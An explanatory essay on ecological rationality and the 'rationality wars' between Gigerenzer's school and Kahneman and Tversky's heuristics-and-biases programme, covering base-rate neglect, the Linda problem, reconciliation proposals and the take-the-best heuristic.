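# Critiques and reconciliations of ecological rationality, including the rationality wars

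## The disease-test problem and the two schools of research

Ecological rationality is the view that a way of thinking is rational when it fits the environment in which a person uses it, even if it breaks the rules of logic or probability. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his research group developed the idea in the 1990s, and their research programme has the same name. They set it against the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who from the early 1970s had collected many cases in which people misjudge probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky explained these errors by heuristics, simple rules of judgment that use only part of the available information, and psychologists call their line of research the heuristics-and-biases programme. The quarrel between the two schools became known as the rationality wars. Some of it concerns facts about how often people go wrong and by what mental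 process. The rest concerns norms, the standards by which a judgment counts as right or wrong. Questions of fact and questions of norms are easily confused, as one medical puzzle shows.

A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of healthy people test positive. Someone tests positive, and you know nothing about their symptoms. What is the chance that they have the disease?

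The easiest way to the answer is to count. Take 1,000 people at random. One of them has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5% test positive as well, which is about 50. That makes about 51 positive results, and only one of them belongs to a sick person, so the chance is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Bayes' rule, the formula of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

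P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

The 0.001 is the base rate, the share of people who have the disease. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, point out that 2% is correct only under assumptions that the original wording left out or left open. The test must catch every real case, and the person must be drawn at random from the population, so that 1 in 1,000 is the right starting probability. Doctors mostly test people who already have symptoms, for whom 1 in 1,000 is too low.

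In 1978 Casscells and colleagues put the problem to faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School. Only 18% of them gave an answer close to the correct figure of 2%, while 45% answered 95%, which is almost fifty times too high.

### Errors from heuristics

Kahneman and Tversky had already produced this kind of mistake, which they called base-rate neglect, in the laboratory. In a 1973 experiment, they gave people short personality sketches and told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The two groups gave almost the same estimates of how likely a given man was to be an engineer. One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his job, so participants had only the base rate to go on, yet the median answer was 50% in both groups.

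Their explanation was representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable it is that someone belongs to a category by how much the person resembles it. Resemblance is often a good guide, but it does not reflect how common the category is. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) later summarized the evidence more mildly, saying that people generally give too little weight to base rates but do not ignore them.

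Representativeness, the usual explanation of base-rate neglect, does not cover the most alarming example of it, the disease-test problem. The problem contains no sketch of the patient and nothing for the patient to resemble. Tversky and Kahneman accepted in 1982 that representativeness could not account for the Harvard answers, and used them to show that even highly educated people miss the importance of base rates in a simple formal problem.

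### The same problem in counts

Cosmides and Tooby chose the disease test because people did so badly on it. They gave it to Stanford students, 25 for each version. Those who got the original wording did no better than people at Harvard had: 12% gave the correct answer, 2%, and 56% answered 95%. Cosmides and Tooby then rewrote the problem in a frequency format, which uses counts of people. One out of every 1,000 Americans has the disease, 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, and a lottery has picked 1,000 Americans. Students had to say how many people would test positive and how many of those would actually have the disease. Of the 50 students in the two groups given this format, 76% answered correctly. In another version, with a base rate of 1 in 100, students had to mark the people who were sick and those who tested positive on a grid of 100 squares, and 92% succeeded (84%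 under stricter scoring).

The rewritten problem was also clearer, so perhaps clarity did the work. To check, they kept the percentages, explained what a false positive is and stated that the test catches every case. That raised the score from 12% to 36%, which is a real gain but less than half of what the counts achieved. They also varied separately how the problem gave its numbers and how it asked for the answer:

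| Share of correct answers | Numbers given as counts | False-positive rate given as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer asked for as "how many out of how many" | 73% | 59% |
| Answer asked for as the chance for one person | 56% | 38% |

Both changes help, independently of each other. These figures come from groups of 25 to 75 students, so the exact effect sizes are not very reliable, but the effects go in the same direction in every comparison.

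The Harvard doctors' answer of 95% had two possible explanations. The charitable one was that they had sensibly discarded the base rate, since real patients are not random draws, and had started from even odds, from which Bayes' rule gives 95.2%. The other was that they had misread "false-positive rate" as the share of positive results that are false, which would make 95% of positives true. Both explanations predict the same answer when the false-positive rate is 5%, so Cosmides and Tooby raised it to 40%, where even odds lead to 71% and the misreading leads to 60%. Fifteen of the 25 students answered 60%, and one answered 71%.

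Most of the people at Stanford who said 95% seem to have misread the question and correctly answered the one they thought they had been given. Psychologists call a participant's understanding of the question "task construal". Misreading does not explain all of the 95% answers, because about three in ten students still gave that answer when the wording ruled the misreading out.

From the results with counts, Cosmides and Tooby concluded that the mind might have evolved mechanisms that follow Bayes' rule when information comes as counts but perform poorly when it does not. They argued that human ancestors never encountered percentages but observed events one at a time, learning, for example, that 5 of the last 20 hunts in the north canyon had succeeded. Such a count is easy to update after the next hunt, and it preserves the sample size, which "25%" does not. On this view, the Harvard result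 reflects a mismatch between the mind and the format of the problem, much as a calculator built for decimal numbers would fail on binary ones.

Two other explanations assume less than the evolutionary one. Gigerenzer and his colleague Ulrich Hoffrage had argued in 1995 that counts require fewer steps of calculation, because they already include the base rate and one only has to divide 1 by 51. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counts make it easy to see one group as part of another, in this case the sick positives among all the positives, and they called the evolutionary explanation speculative. In the Stanford experiments, at least seven of the nine students who solved the clarified percentage version had converted it into counts on their own, and the only student whose notes showed an attempt at Bayes' formula got the wrong answer, 99.905%. This is good evidence that counts help, but the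 experiments cannot show which of the three explanations is right.

The practical use does not depend on the answer. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) reports teaching about 1,000 gynaecologists in continuing-education courses. At first, about 80% of them could not interpret basic statistics on what a positive mammogram means for a woman's chance of having breast cancer. After an hour's training with counts and similar tools, almost all could.

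### Simon's bounded rationality and the adaptive toolbox

Frequency formats are only one part of ecological rationality, and an odd one in that Bayes' rule is still the standard for a correct answer. The wider programme goes back to Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who coined the term "bounded rationality". Simon asked how people decide well with limited time, knowledge and computing power. Even in chess, where a best move always exists, no player or computer can find it in a reasonable time by checking every possibility. Simon compared the answer to his question to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the mind with its limits and the other is the structure of the environment. Researchers therefore have to study both to understand how people decide.

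His best-known example is satisficing. Someone looking for a flat cannot see every flat in the city, so they set a standard in advance and take the first one that meets it. Many economists instead read bounded rationality as the search for the best possible decision, taking into account the time and effort spent searching. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, reject that reading. To stop at exactly the point where further search is no longer worth the time and effort, a person would have to know what it would gain them, and working that out can take more knowledge and calculation than the original problem did.

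They propose instead that the mind holds an adaptive toolbox, a set of heuristics, each suited to some tasks and not to others. Each heuristic has rules for where to look for information, when to stop looking and how to decide from what was found. The most famous, take-the-best, decides between two options on the first good cue that separates them. They open with a medical example, a scheme Breiman and colleagues had designed to sort heart-attack patients with at most three yes-or-no questions. The scheme classes patients as high risk if their lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours is 91 or below. It classes the remaining patients as low risk if they are 62.5 or younger, and sorts the older ones by whether they have a racing heartbeat. It ignores most of what a hospital measures, yet it sorted patients more accurately than some quite complex statistical methods.

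A heuristic is ecologically rational, in Todd and Gigerenzer's definition, to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment. By this standard, a doctor who uses the three questions does well if the patients end up in the right ward, whether or not the reasoning follows probability theory. With the disease test, the standard was probability theory itself, and Gigerenzer's side was showing that people can meet it when given the right format. Both claims may be true, but they defend human reason on different grounds, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

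### The 1996 exchange

An essay by Gigerenzer (1991) led the two schools to debate each other directly in the journal *Psychological Review*. The essay credited the heuristics-and-biases programme with making judgment under uncertainty a central topic of psychology, but attacked nearly everything else about it. Gigerenzer argued that representativeness and the programme's other heuristics were largely undefined, and that researchers could use them after the fact to explain almost anything.

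Kahneman and Tversky answered that this "misses the point", because experimenters can measure representativeness without defining it in advance. They had asked one group to rank occupations by how well a described person matched the stereotype of each, and a second group to rank them by how likely the person was to be in each. The two rankings were nearly identical. The probability rankings did not shift towards those of a third group, which saw no description and ranked the occupations by how common they are. The results could have been different, so the hypothesis is testable, at least in this setting.

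In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) still objected that the heuristics were "too vague to count as explanations", and compared them to inkblots into which researchers read what they like. His best example is that researchers can use representativeness to explain why people give base rates too little weight and anchoring, which means starting from a number and adjusting too little, to explain why they give them too much, so one or the other will fit whatever happens. He wanted models of the mental process that were precise enough to predict when each result will appear. Kahneman and Tversky replied in a postscript that much good psychology would fail such a test, and pointed to the Gestalt rules of how people group shapes, which have stayed useful without specifying the grouping for every display.

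The ranking studies show that people rely on resemblance in one kind of task. As Gigerenzer pointed out, the studies do not establish when people will rely on it and when they will rely on something else. Critics later made the same objection to his own work. They argued that a toolbox of heuristics can also accommodate almost any result if there is no firm rule for which heuristic the mind uses.

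The two sides disagreed less about frequencies than their tone suggests. Kahneman and Tversky cited an experiment by Gluck and Bower to show that counting cases does not eliminate base-rate errors. Participants diagnosed imaginary patients over 250 rounds, with feedback after each. One disease was three times as common as the other, yet participants later estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease as if the two diseases were equally common. Gigerenzer replied that Gluck and Bower themselves had described the base rate as underused, not ignored, and that he had never said all frequency judgments were sound. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that they did not dispute his claim if it was only that counts sometimes reduce some errors.

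The two schools also disagreed about norms for judging single cases. Many statisticians define probability as how often something happens in a long series, so for them "the chance that this patient is ill" has no correct value. Gigerenzer concluded that psychologists may not simply apply the rules of probability to judgments about single cases and call every departure an error. Kahneman and Tversky called this position "normative agnosticism" and found it absurd. They argued that a person is surely less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken. The philosopher Vranas (2000) argues in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* that the label overstates Gigerenzer's position. On Vranas's reading, Gigerenzer allows that there are norms for single cases but objects that the other school took their existence and content for granted.

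### The name, and Gigerenzer's three parties

The phrase "rationality wars" comes from *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002), in which the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop argued that most of the conflict was rhetoric. They saw two camps, while Gigerenzer, looking back in 2024, counts three and says he writes as a contestant rather than an observer.

In Gigerenzer's account, the first party is logical rationality, which requires consistent preferences, beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, and choosing the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. It rose to prominence during the Cold War, when strategists hoped that calculation could keep human folly from starting a nuclear war. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its axioms, thought it fit only for "small worlds" in which every possible outcome is known beforehand,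 but others made it universal. The second party is the bias programme, which, he says, kept the universal norm and blamed the human mind for each departure from it. Ecological rationality came third and was meant for large worlds, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes.

He also offers an explanation for why people seemed to turn irrational around 1970. In 1967, a review of 110 articles concluded that people are fairly good intuitive statisticians. By 2020 it had 479 citations, while Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, which argued the opposite, had more than 15,000. The experiments also changed. In a study that Tversky ran as a doctoral student, each participant had 1,000 trials to learn the odds. Later experiments often consisted of a written puzzle that took a few minutes and involved no learning.

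His opponents would dispute parts of this. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky described their standards as "eclectic and often objective", and some of their best-known studies compared people's estimates with facts, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The argument about learning is harder to dismiss, although Gluck and Bower's participants still gave the base rate too little weight after 250 practice rounds.

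## The Linda problem: two proposals to end the dispute

The Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman devised in the early 1980s, is among the most criticised findings of the heuristics-and-biases programme. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then rank eight statements about her by probability, of which only two matter: "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

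Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be the more probable one. Probability theory calls this the conjunction rule. For any A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported that 85% of participants broke the conjunction rule, and attributed this to representativeness, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Training in statistics made little difference. *Rationality Disputes* (Rysiew, 2008) cites an earlier study in which 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics broke the rule, as did 85% of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school.

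People who see "bank teller" listed with "feminist bank teller" may take it to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and on that reading their ranking breaks no rule. To address this possibility, Tversky and Kahneman wrote another version specifying that "bank teller" included both feminists and non-feminists. The share of people who broke the rule fell to 57%, so the misreading seems to explain about a third of the errors, but most people still made the mistake.

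Asking for counts has a larger effect. Gigerenzer would ask people to imagine 100 women like Linda and say how many are bank tellers and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. The error then largely disappears. He adds that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget also asked about numbers of things, and found that 12-year-olds could see that a subset cannot be larger than the whole set. Neither school disputes that counts help here, but they disagree about what the original answers show. Two proposals from around 2000 tried to settle that disagreement.

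### Core claims and rhetoric

Samuels and colleagues thought that most of the dispute was over claims that neither side would defend when being careful. They call a claim "core" if it is central to the research, it has some support in the evidence, and its advocates endorse it when they are being careful. The bias programme's core claims are that people's judgments regularly break the appropriate norms on many probability problems, and that heuristics explain many of these failures. Its rhetoric is much stronger. One supporter, Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, described humans as "a species that is uniformly probability-blind".

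They put the evolutionary psychologists on the other side, and count Gigerenzer among them along with Cosmides and Tooby. This group's core claims are that people judge properly on many problems, and that they often do so because natural selection gave the mind mechanisms suited to the kind of information our ancestors met. In its rhetoric, the group also suggests that nobody need worry about human irrationality.

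The word "many" appears in both sets of core claims, so both can be true. Kahneman and Tversky had complained that Gigerenzer overstated his case by leaving out words such as "some" and "often". Samuels and colleagues make the same complaint about Kahneman and Tversky, who wrote in 1973 that people "rely on a limited number of heuristics" without saying whether they meant always or only often.

To show that no deep disagreement remains, the three philosophers ask what each side assesses and by what standard. One can assess people's judgments, such as the answer "95%" to the disease test, or the mental mechanisms that produce them. The standard may be the rules of logic and probability. It may be accuracy, either in the present environment or on the kind of information that natural selection shaped the mechanism to handle, which roughly means the environment of our ancestors. Or it may be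 optimality under constraints, which a mechanism can meet while still making mistakes, much as a well-designed visual system is open to illusions. They go through the combinations one by one:

| Standard | People's judgments | Mental mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of logic and probability | Both sides accept that people break the rules on some problems and keep them on others | Both can accept that some mechanisms follow the rules and others do not |
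| Accuracy in the present environment | Both think that many judgments are accurate and many are not | Both can accept a mixture |
| Accuracy in the ancestral environment | Evolutionary psychologists expect accuracy; the bias programme is silent | The same |
| Optimality under constraints | Does not apply | Evolutionary psychologists think some mechanisms are optimal; the bias programme does not deny it |

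Samuels and colleagues mainly argue that a method can only improve reasoning that was faulty to begin with. As they put it, "If it ain't broken you can't fix it." Gigerenzer and his colleagues teach doctors to turn percentages into counts, and they report that the doctors then reason better, as measured by Bayes' rule, which the bias programme also uses.

They make a similar point about mechanisms. Suppose the mind has a device that works on counts and cannot process percentages. This would explain why the device does nothing when a doctor reads "5%", but not why the doctor then gives the base rate too little weight rather than too much. Some other, less reliable mechanism must produce that error, as researchers in the bias programme have argued all along.

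This argument is hard to reject for the disease test, because the doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to be ill, and 95% is wrong however the doctor arrived at it. The argument is harder to apply to the Linda problem, because it requires the version with counts to be the same question as the original. If participants took "probable" to mean something else in the original, the rewording changed the question and may not have corrected any error.

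### Is "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" meaningful?

Samuels and colleagues accept that three disputes remain: whether probability theory gives a single correct answer to problems such as the disease test, whether heuristics like representativeness are precise enough to explain anything, and what "probability" means. They discuss only the last at length.

Frequentist statisticians define probability by counting cases. They can assign a probability of death to fifty-year-old male Bavarian pub-owners as a group, but not to any one of these men, because each belongs to many groups with different death rates. In the early 1990s, Gigerenzer used this view to argue that no judgment about a single event can violate probability theory, and that the answers about Linda are therefore not errors.

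The philosophers accept frequentism for the sake of argument and object that people would still be making a mistake. If the question about Linda is meaningless, people should respond with "Huh?" rather than a ranking, just as nobody should answer yes or no to "Is Linda taller than?" It is hard to blame the experimenter for forcing people to answer nonsense, because ordinary people talk about the chances of single events all the time outside the laboratory. People forced to answer nonsense should also answer more or less at random, but nearly all of them make the same choice. The frequentist defence also conflicts with Gigerenzer's own claim that stating the problem in counts improves people's answers, since it implies that the original answers were not wrong.

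This argument defeats the claim that single-event probabilities are meaningless and that the participants therefore did nothing wrong. It is much weaker against Gigerenzer's 2024 position that anyone may assign probabilities to single events but may not impose the practice on others as a norm. He objects to the Linda problem because "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "supported by evidence" in everyday language. Someone who takes the word in either of these senses has understood a meaningful question and has no reason to say "Huh?".

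The philosopher Thomas Sturm defends a similar reading in an interview with Andrea Polonioli. He argues that people sensibly treat the experimenter's description of Linda as evidence about which statement is more credible. Sturm points out that researchers in the bias programme criticise people here for paying attention to evidence, although elsewhere they criticise people for clinging to beliefs despite contrary evidence.

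The success of the version with counts does not prove that ambiguity caused the error. Using counts removes the word "probable", but it also makes it easy to see that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, which is how Kahneman and Tversky explain the improvement. A test would have to change only one of these factors.

### Does the peace hold?

Several cells of the grid are marked as agreement only because one side has not addressed the question. On accuracy in the ancestral environment, Samuels and colleagues write that supporters of the bias programme have said nothing, and conclude that there can be no disagreement. On optimality, they note that these supporters have never denied that some mechanisms are optimal. The lack of contradiction in print does not show a consensus, since a psychologist who had never considered the question might well disagree once asked. The word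 "many" also leaves room for disagreement, because two people can agree that many judgments are sound and many are not, and still disagree about whether a government should trust its citizens to choose a pension.

Gigerenzer rejects the three philosophers' proposal for another reason. He says they took the dispute to be about how rational people are, with one school calling the glass half empty and the other half full, when it is about what rationality is. This is too harsh, since they distinguish four standards and admit that the correct answer to some problems is disputed. But they never ask which of those standards people ought to meet.

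Sturm makes the same objection and adds that Gigerenzer is not really committed to evolutionary psychology. This matters because two of the seven live cells and the main defence of the optimality cell concern the ancestral environment. According to Sturm, Michael Bishop, one of the three, has since changed his views.

Rysiew sets out the philosophical case against making logic and probability the whole of rationality. If the point of reasoning is to reach true beliefs, any reliable method should count as rational, whether or not it follows formal rules. Some formal demands are also impossible to meet. Checking 138 beliefs for consistency with a truth table would take about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows. But the reliability standard has a problem too, because a person can reach the right answer by a rule that ignores most of the evidence, and many philosophers would hesitate to call the resulting belief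 rational.

The impossibility argument cannot defend people's answers to the Linda problem, because applying the conjunction rule takes only one comparison, which a child can make. Appealing to the environment doesn't help either, since feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers in any environment. Gigerenzer's better defence is that breaking the rule does no harm. With Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer searched more than a thousand articles on the conjunction rule and other supposed biases for evidence that violations make people poorer, less healthy or shorter-lived, and found none. That finding deserves to be taken seriously, although an experiment consisting of a short written puzzle could hardly have detected such harm.

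In *Rationality wars*, the philosopher Hortal (2025) argues that each discipline has its own concept of rationality, fitted to its methods and aims, and that Samuels and colleagues underestimated how deep these differences go. A policy on retirement savings can draw on both schools by combining automatic enrolment, to overcome procrastination, with a rule of thumb such as "save 15%", to help people decide for themselves.

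This kind of pluralism works when the standards are used for different purposes. It helps less when the same answer is right by one standard and wrong by the other, as in the Linda problem. Knowing that both schools are valid within their own limits does not help a teacher decide whether to mark that answer right or wrong.

### Asking who gets it right

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West made the other proposal in 2000. They looked at who gives which answer, whereas both schools had argued from the answer most people give.

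The idea goes back to a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Tversky, who suggested that the better people understand a sound principle, the more readily they will accept it. They showed people arguments for and against one axiom of expected utility theory. People found the case against it at least as convincing and mostly kept to their choices. By that standard, the result counted against the axiom. Stanovich and West turned the idea into a prediction about ability. Scores on different mental tests almost always rise together, so if the textbook answer to a reasoning problem is correct, students who do well on other tests should give it more often. If abler students give it less often, psychologists may be applying the wrong norm or misjudging how participants understand the question.

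Critics of the bias programme had used this reasoning themselves. The philosopher L. J. Cohen, for instance, argued that people's slowness to revise their beliefs was probably not a defect, because it was unrelated to ability.

Stanovich and West gave the Linda problem to 150 students. The 121 who broke the conjunction rule scored on average 82 points lower on the SAT, the American university admissions test, than the 29 who followed it. The difference was 0.746 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who followed the rule would outscore one who broke it about seven times in ten. When the problem used counts, the gap shrank greatly or disappeared.

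This counts against the view that breaking the rule shows skill at inferring unstated meaning, because abler students would then be expected to break it more often. It also makes random carelessness an unlikely explanation. Across a range of other reasoning tasks, students who did badly on one tended to do badly on others, a pattern that random carelessness would not produce.

Still, the result is weaker than it looks. Only 29 students followed the rule, and high scorers may have had more teaching in probability or a better sense of what a test-setter wants. Ability makes people more likely to follow the rule but does not make it obvious, since 85% of the Stanford decision scientists, who were presumably as able as anyone in the sample, broke it.

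### Two kinds of thinking

Stanovich and West explained the pattern with dual-process theory, which holds that there are two types of thinking. One is fast, automatic and largely unconscious, and uses context and background knowledge to fill gaps and infer what a speaker means. The other is slow and deliberate, requires a lot of mental capacity, and can set context aside to apply an abstract rule. In the Linda problem, fast thinking leads to "feminist bank teller" and slow thinking leads to the conjunction rule. Students with more capacity are more likely to override the fast answer. When the problem uses counts, both types of thinking lead to the same answer, so ability no longer matters.

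The theory also gave them a way to reconcile the schools. They argued that evolution shaped fast thinking to spread our genes, whereas slow thinking mainly serves the person's own goals. These usually coincide, but people who use contraception, the most obvious example, pursue their own ends at the expense of their genes. A less obvious example is probability matching. Suppose a red light comes on 70% of the time and a green one 30%, at random, and you have to guess which is next. Always guessing red is right 70% of the time, but people tend to guess red on about 70% of rounds, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Gigerenzer had shown that matching could be a stable strategy in evolution, but it still loses money for the guesser. On this account, many so-called biases are adaptive, as evolutionary psychologists claim, but can still hurt us, as the bias programme claims.

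Assigning heuristics to the genes and calculation to the person misrepresents Gigerenzer's position. He claims that simple rules often serve people's own goals better than elaborate calculation. The three heart-attack questions, for example, serve the goals of today's patients and doctors, and their success has nothing to do with anyone's genes.

### When abler students depart from Bayes' rule

The disease problem raised a difficulty for the method. Stanovich and West used a clear version of the problem, in which students were told what a false positive is, that the test catches every case, and that the person was chosen at random. Students who answered above 90% had higher ability scores than those who answered below 10%, the range that counted as Bayesian.

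The same thing happened with a problem about a hit-and-run taxi. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was blue. Bayes' rule gives a 41% chance that it was, but the more able students tended to trust the witness and answer above 70%. Few people moved towards the standard solution on either problem after reading an explanation of it.

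By their own test, Stanovich and West had to take seriously the possibility that Bayes' rule is the wrong norm here, and they noted that philosophers had long disputed whether such base rates are relevant to a single case. This is hard to accept for the disease test, because once the question says that the person was picked at random, the answer can be found by counting. The method or the scoring is more likely to be at fault. The "below 10%" category also included students who merely repeated the base rate of 0.1% or the error rate of 5%, which they could have done without reasoning well. Stanovich and West themselves suspected that many of the "Bayesian" students had not used anything like Bayesian reasoning.

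In 2008 they reported that, across seven studies, many classic biases were unrelated to ability, including framing effects, base-rate neglect and the conjunction error itself. In most of these studies each student saw only one version of a problem and so could not compare versions. The researchers argued that ability helps only if people notice that their first answer needs correcting. This is plausible, but it makes the method much less useful for judging norms. In 2000 they had treated the lack of a link with ability as a sign that the norm might be wrong, though a weaker sign than a negative link. Under the 2008 explanation, the same result could equally mean that the norm was right and people had not noticed that their first answer conflicted with it.

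In 2011 the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also challenged the theory of two types, arguing that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, and often the same ones. A doctor may work through the three heart-attack questions step by step as a student and answer them without thinking ten years later. They also argued that the features usually attributed to intuition, such as being fast, unconscious and associative, do not reliably occur together. They proposed a single account in which people select a rule according to the task, their mental resources at the time and how well the rule seems to fit the situation.

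Jonathan Evans, another dual-process theorist, replied with Stanovich in 2013. They conceded that speed and lack of awareness were only typical features of the first type, not defining ones. They also rejected the popular idea that fast thinking causes the errors and slow thinking gives the right answers. They still distinguished the two types by whether a process needs working memory, the limited store in which people hold what they are thinking about, and considered it irrelevant whether both types follow rules. In support, they cited experiments in which a time limit, or a second task that occupies working memory, pushes people towards the intuitive answer.

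This narrower theory is easier to defend, but it does less to settle the dispute. Even if two types of thinking differ in their use of working memory, it does not follow that one serves the genes and the other serves the person, or that the slower answer is the rational one. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's alternative is also incomplete, because they describe what influences the choice of a rule but give no procedure precise enough to predict which rule a person will use.

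## The city-size task: can the adaptive toolbox be tested?

Gigerenzer had asked for models of thinking precise enough to fail a test. Take-the-best, the best-known heuristic in his adaptive toolbox, is such a model. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) presents it using the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Unlike in the Linda problem, nobody disputes what counts as a correct answer, because the populations can be looked up in an almanac.

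Someone using take-the-best goes through these steps:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, recall the best cue, meaning the feature that most reliably goes with a larger population.
3. If one city has the feature and the other, as far as you know, does not, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next-best cue. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

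The "best" cue is the one with the highest validity, v, which is the number of right inferences divided by all the inferences the cue allows:

v = R / (R + W)

A feature's validity is R/(R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which the city with the feature is larger and W is the number in which it is smaller. Pairs in which both cities or neither have the feature do not count. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. Berlin, the national capital, is larger than the 82 other cities, so being the capital has a validity of 82/82, or 1. But this feature is nearly useless because it settles only 2% of the pairs. Having a football team in the top league distinguishes the cities in 30% of the pairs, and the city with the team is larger in 87% of those.

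Take-the-best can be used to judge whether Cologne or Essen has more inhabitants. Neither is the capital, so the first cue does not help. The second cue is whether the city was once an exposition site, and both were. The third is whether it had a football team, and only Cologne did. Take-the-best therefore chooses Cologne, correctly (953,551 inhabitants against 626,973), without using the fact that Essen lies in the industrial belt. The same three cues also favour Dortmund over Essen, but Essen is larger by about 28,000 people.

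### Fitting known data and predicting new data

Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with five methods that use every cue. One was multiple regression, which gives each cue a weight and adds up the results. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew anywhere from none to all of the facts about them. On average, take-the-best got 65.8% of the pairs right. The closest of the five, which adds up each city's features weighted by validity, also got 65.8%, and regression got 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up about 6 pieces of information per pair, while the other methods used all 20.

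Regression had calculated its weights from the actual populations, so this contest measured how well each method fits known data. It also barely separated good methods from mediocre ones. A version of take-the-best that tried the cues in random order still scored 64.7%. Two of the linear methods did worse, at about 62%, but only because they sometimes preferred a city the person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave them the recognition step as well, the gap disappeared. Part of the victory therefore came from recognition rather than from deciding on a single reason.

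Prediction is the harder test. Czerlinski and colleagues (1999) let each method learn from part of a data set and then judge cases it had not seen. They used 20 data sets, on subjects ranging from house prices to how long different mammals sleep. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
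| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Counting cues for and against, all weighted equally | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| One reason, cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression wins on known data and loses on new data. It has to estimate a weight for every cue, and in a small sample those weights partly reflect accidents. Statisticians call this overfitting. They split a method's expected squared error into three parts:

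error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains however much data a prediction method gets, because the method is too simple to capture the real pattern. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. A simple rule can have more bias than a complex one and still predict better if its variance is much lower. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, use this to reject the usual view that heuristics save effort but reduce accuracy.

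How well take-the-best performs also depends on the environment. Suppose three cues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1. The two weaker cues together can never outweigh the strongest, so take-the-best, which stops at the first cue that separates the cities, gives the same answer as adding up all the weighted cues. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the weaker cues together can outweigh the strongest, and when they do, the two methods give different answers. This gives "fit between a heuristic and an environment" a precise meaning that can be checked with arithmetic.

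### Other methods do about as well

Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, doubted that take-the-best was unusually accurate. They tested it on the German cities against four learning methods common in psychology and artificial intelligence. Two of these judge a new pair by its similarity to remembered pairs, one is a small neural network, and the other builds decision trees. Take-the-best did best with little training data and slightly worse than the others with a lot. Overall, the scores were too close for the task to distinguish the methods well.

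Gigerenzer argued to Chater and colleagues that small samples matter most because people usually have little to learn from. This is a fair point, especially as Chater and colleagues tested each method on all the pairs, including those it had learned from, so their results with large samples are closer to measures of fit than of prediction. But they also cite simulations by Persson and Juslin (1999) in which two other methods beat take-the-best on small samples: one that works from remembered examples, and ridge regression, which guards against overfitting by pulling all the weights towards zero.

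Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) explained why such methods might do better. In Bayesian inference, a prior is what one assumes before seeing the data, in this case about how much each cue matters. They proved that Bayesian inference turns into take-the-best or simple counting when particular priors become infinitely strong, so that the data can no longer change the relative weights of the cues. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no prior at all. In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength gave the best predictions. On this account, heuristics do well because they carry good assumptions about the environment, and ignoring information is only a crude way of keeping those assumptions. However, the analysis leaves out the time and effort that thinking takes, so a person in a hurry may still be better off with a heuristic.

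Chater and colleagues also had a more basic objection. Gigerenzer and Goldstein presented their result as proof that a mind can succeed without meeting the classical norms of rational inference. But regression is a practical tool, not one of those norms, and it assumes that cues simply add up, which they often don't. Beating it is therefore little evidence against probability theory, which may explain why take-the-best works. Similarly, an engineer could derive the shape of a bird's wing from aerodynamics, although the bird has calculated nothing. The objection seems right, but Gigerenzer can accept that probability theory explains the heuristic's success and still hold that people should be judged by whether they pick the larger city.

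They also questioned whether using few cues is an advantage for a brain. Looking up six facts is faster than looking up twenty if the mind fetches them one at a time. If it fetches them all at once, as it seems to do when understanding speech or controlling movement, using fewer cues may save no time. Only experiments on people can settle whether it does.

### When any answer fits

Take-the-best on its own is easy to refute, but the toolbox is not. Suppose one city has a top-league football team but no university, state government or intercity station, and another has those three but no team. Take-the-best picks the first city as the larger. Tallying, a heuristic that counts features, picks the second. If the toolbox contains both heuristics and no rule specifies which one a person will use, either answer is consistent with the toolbox.

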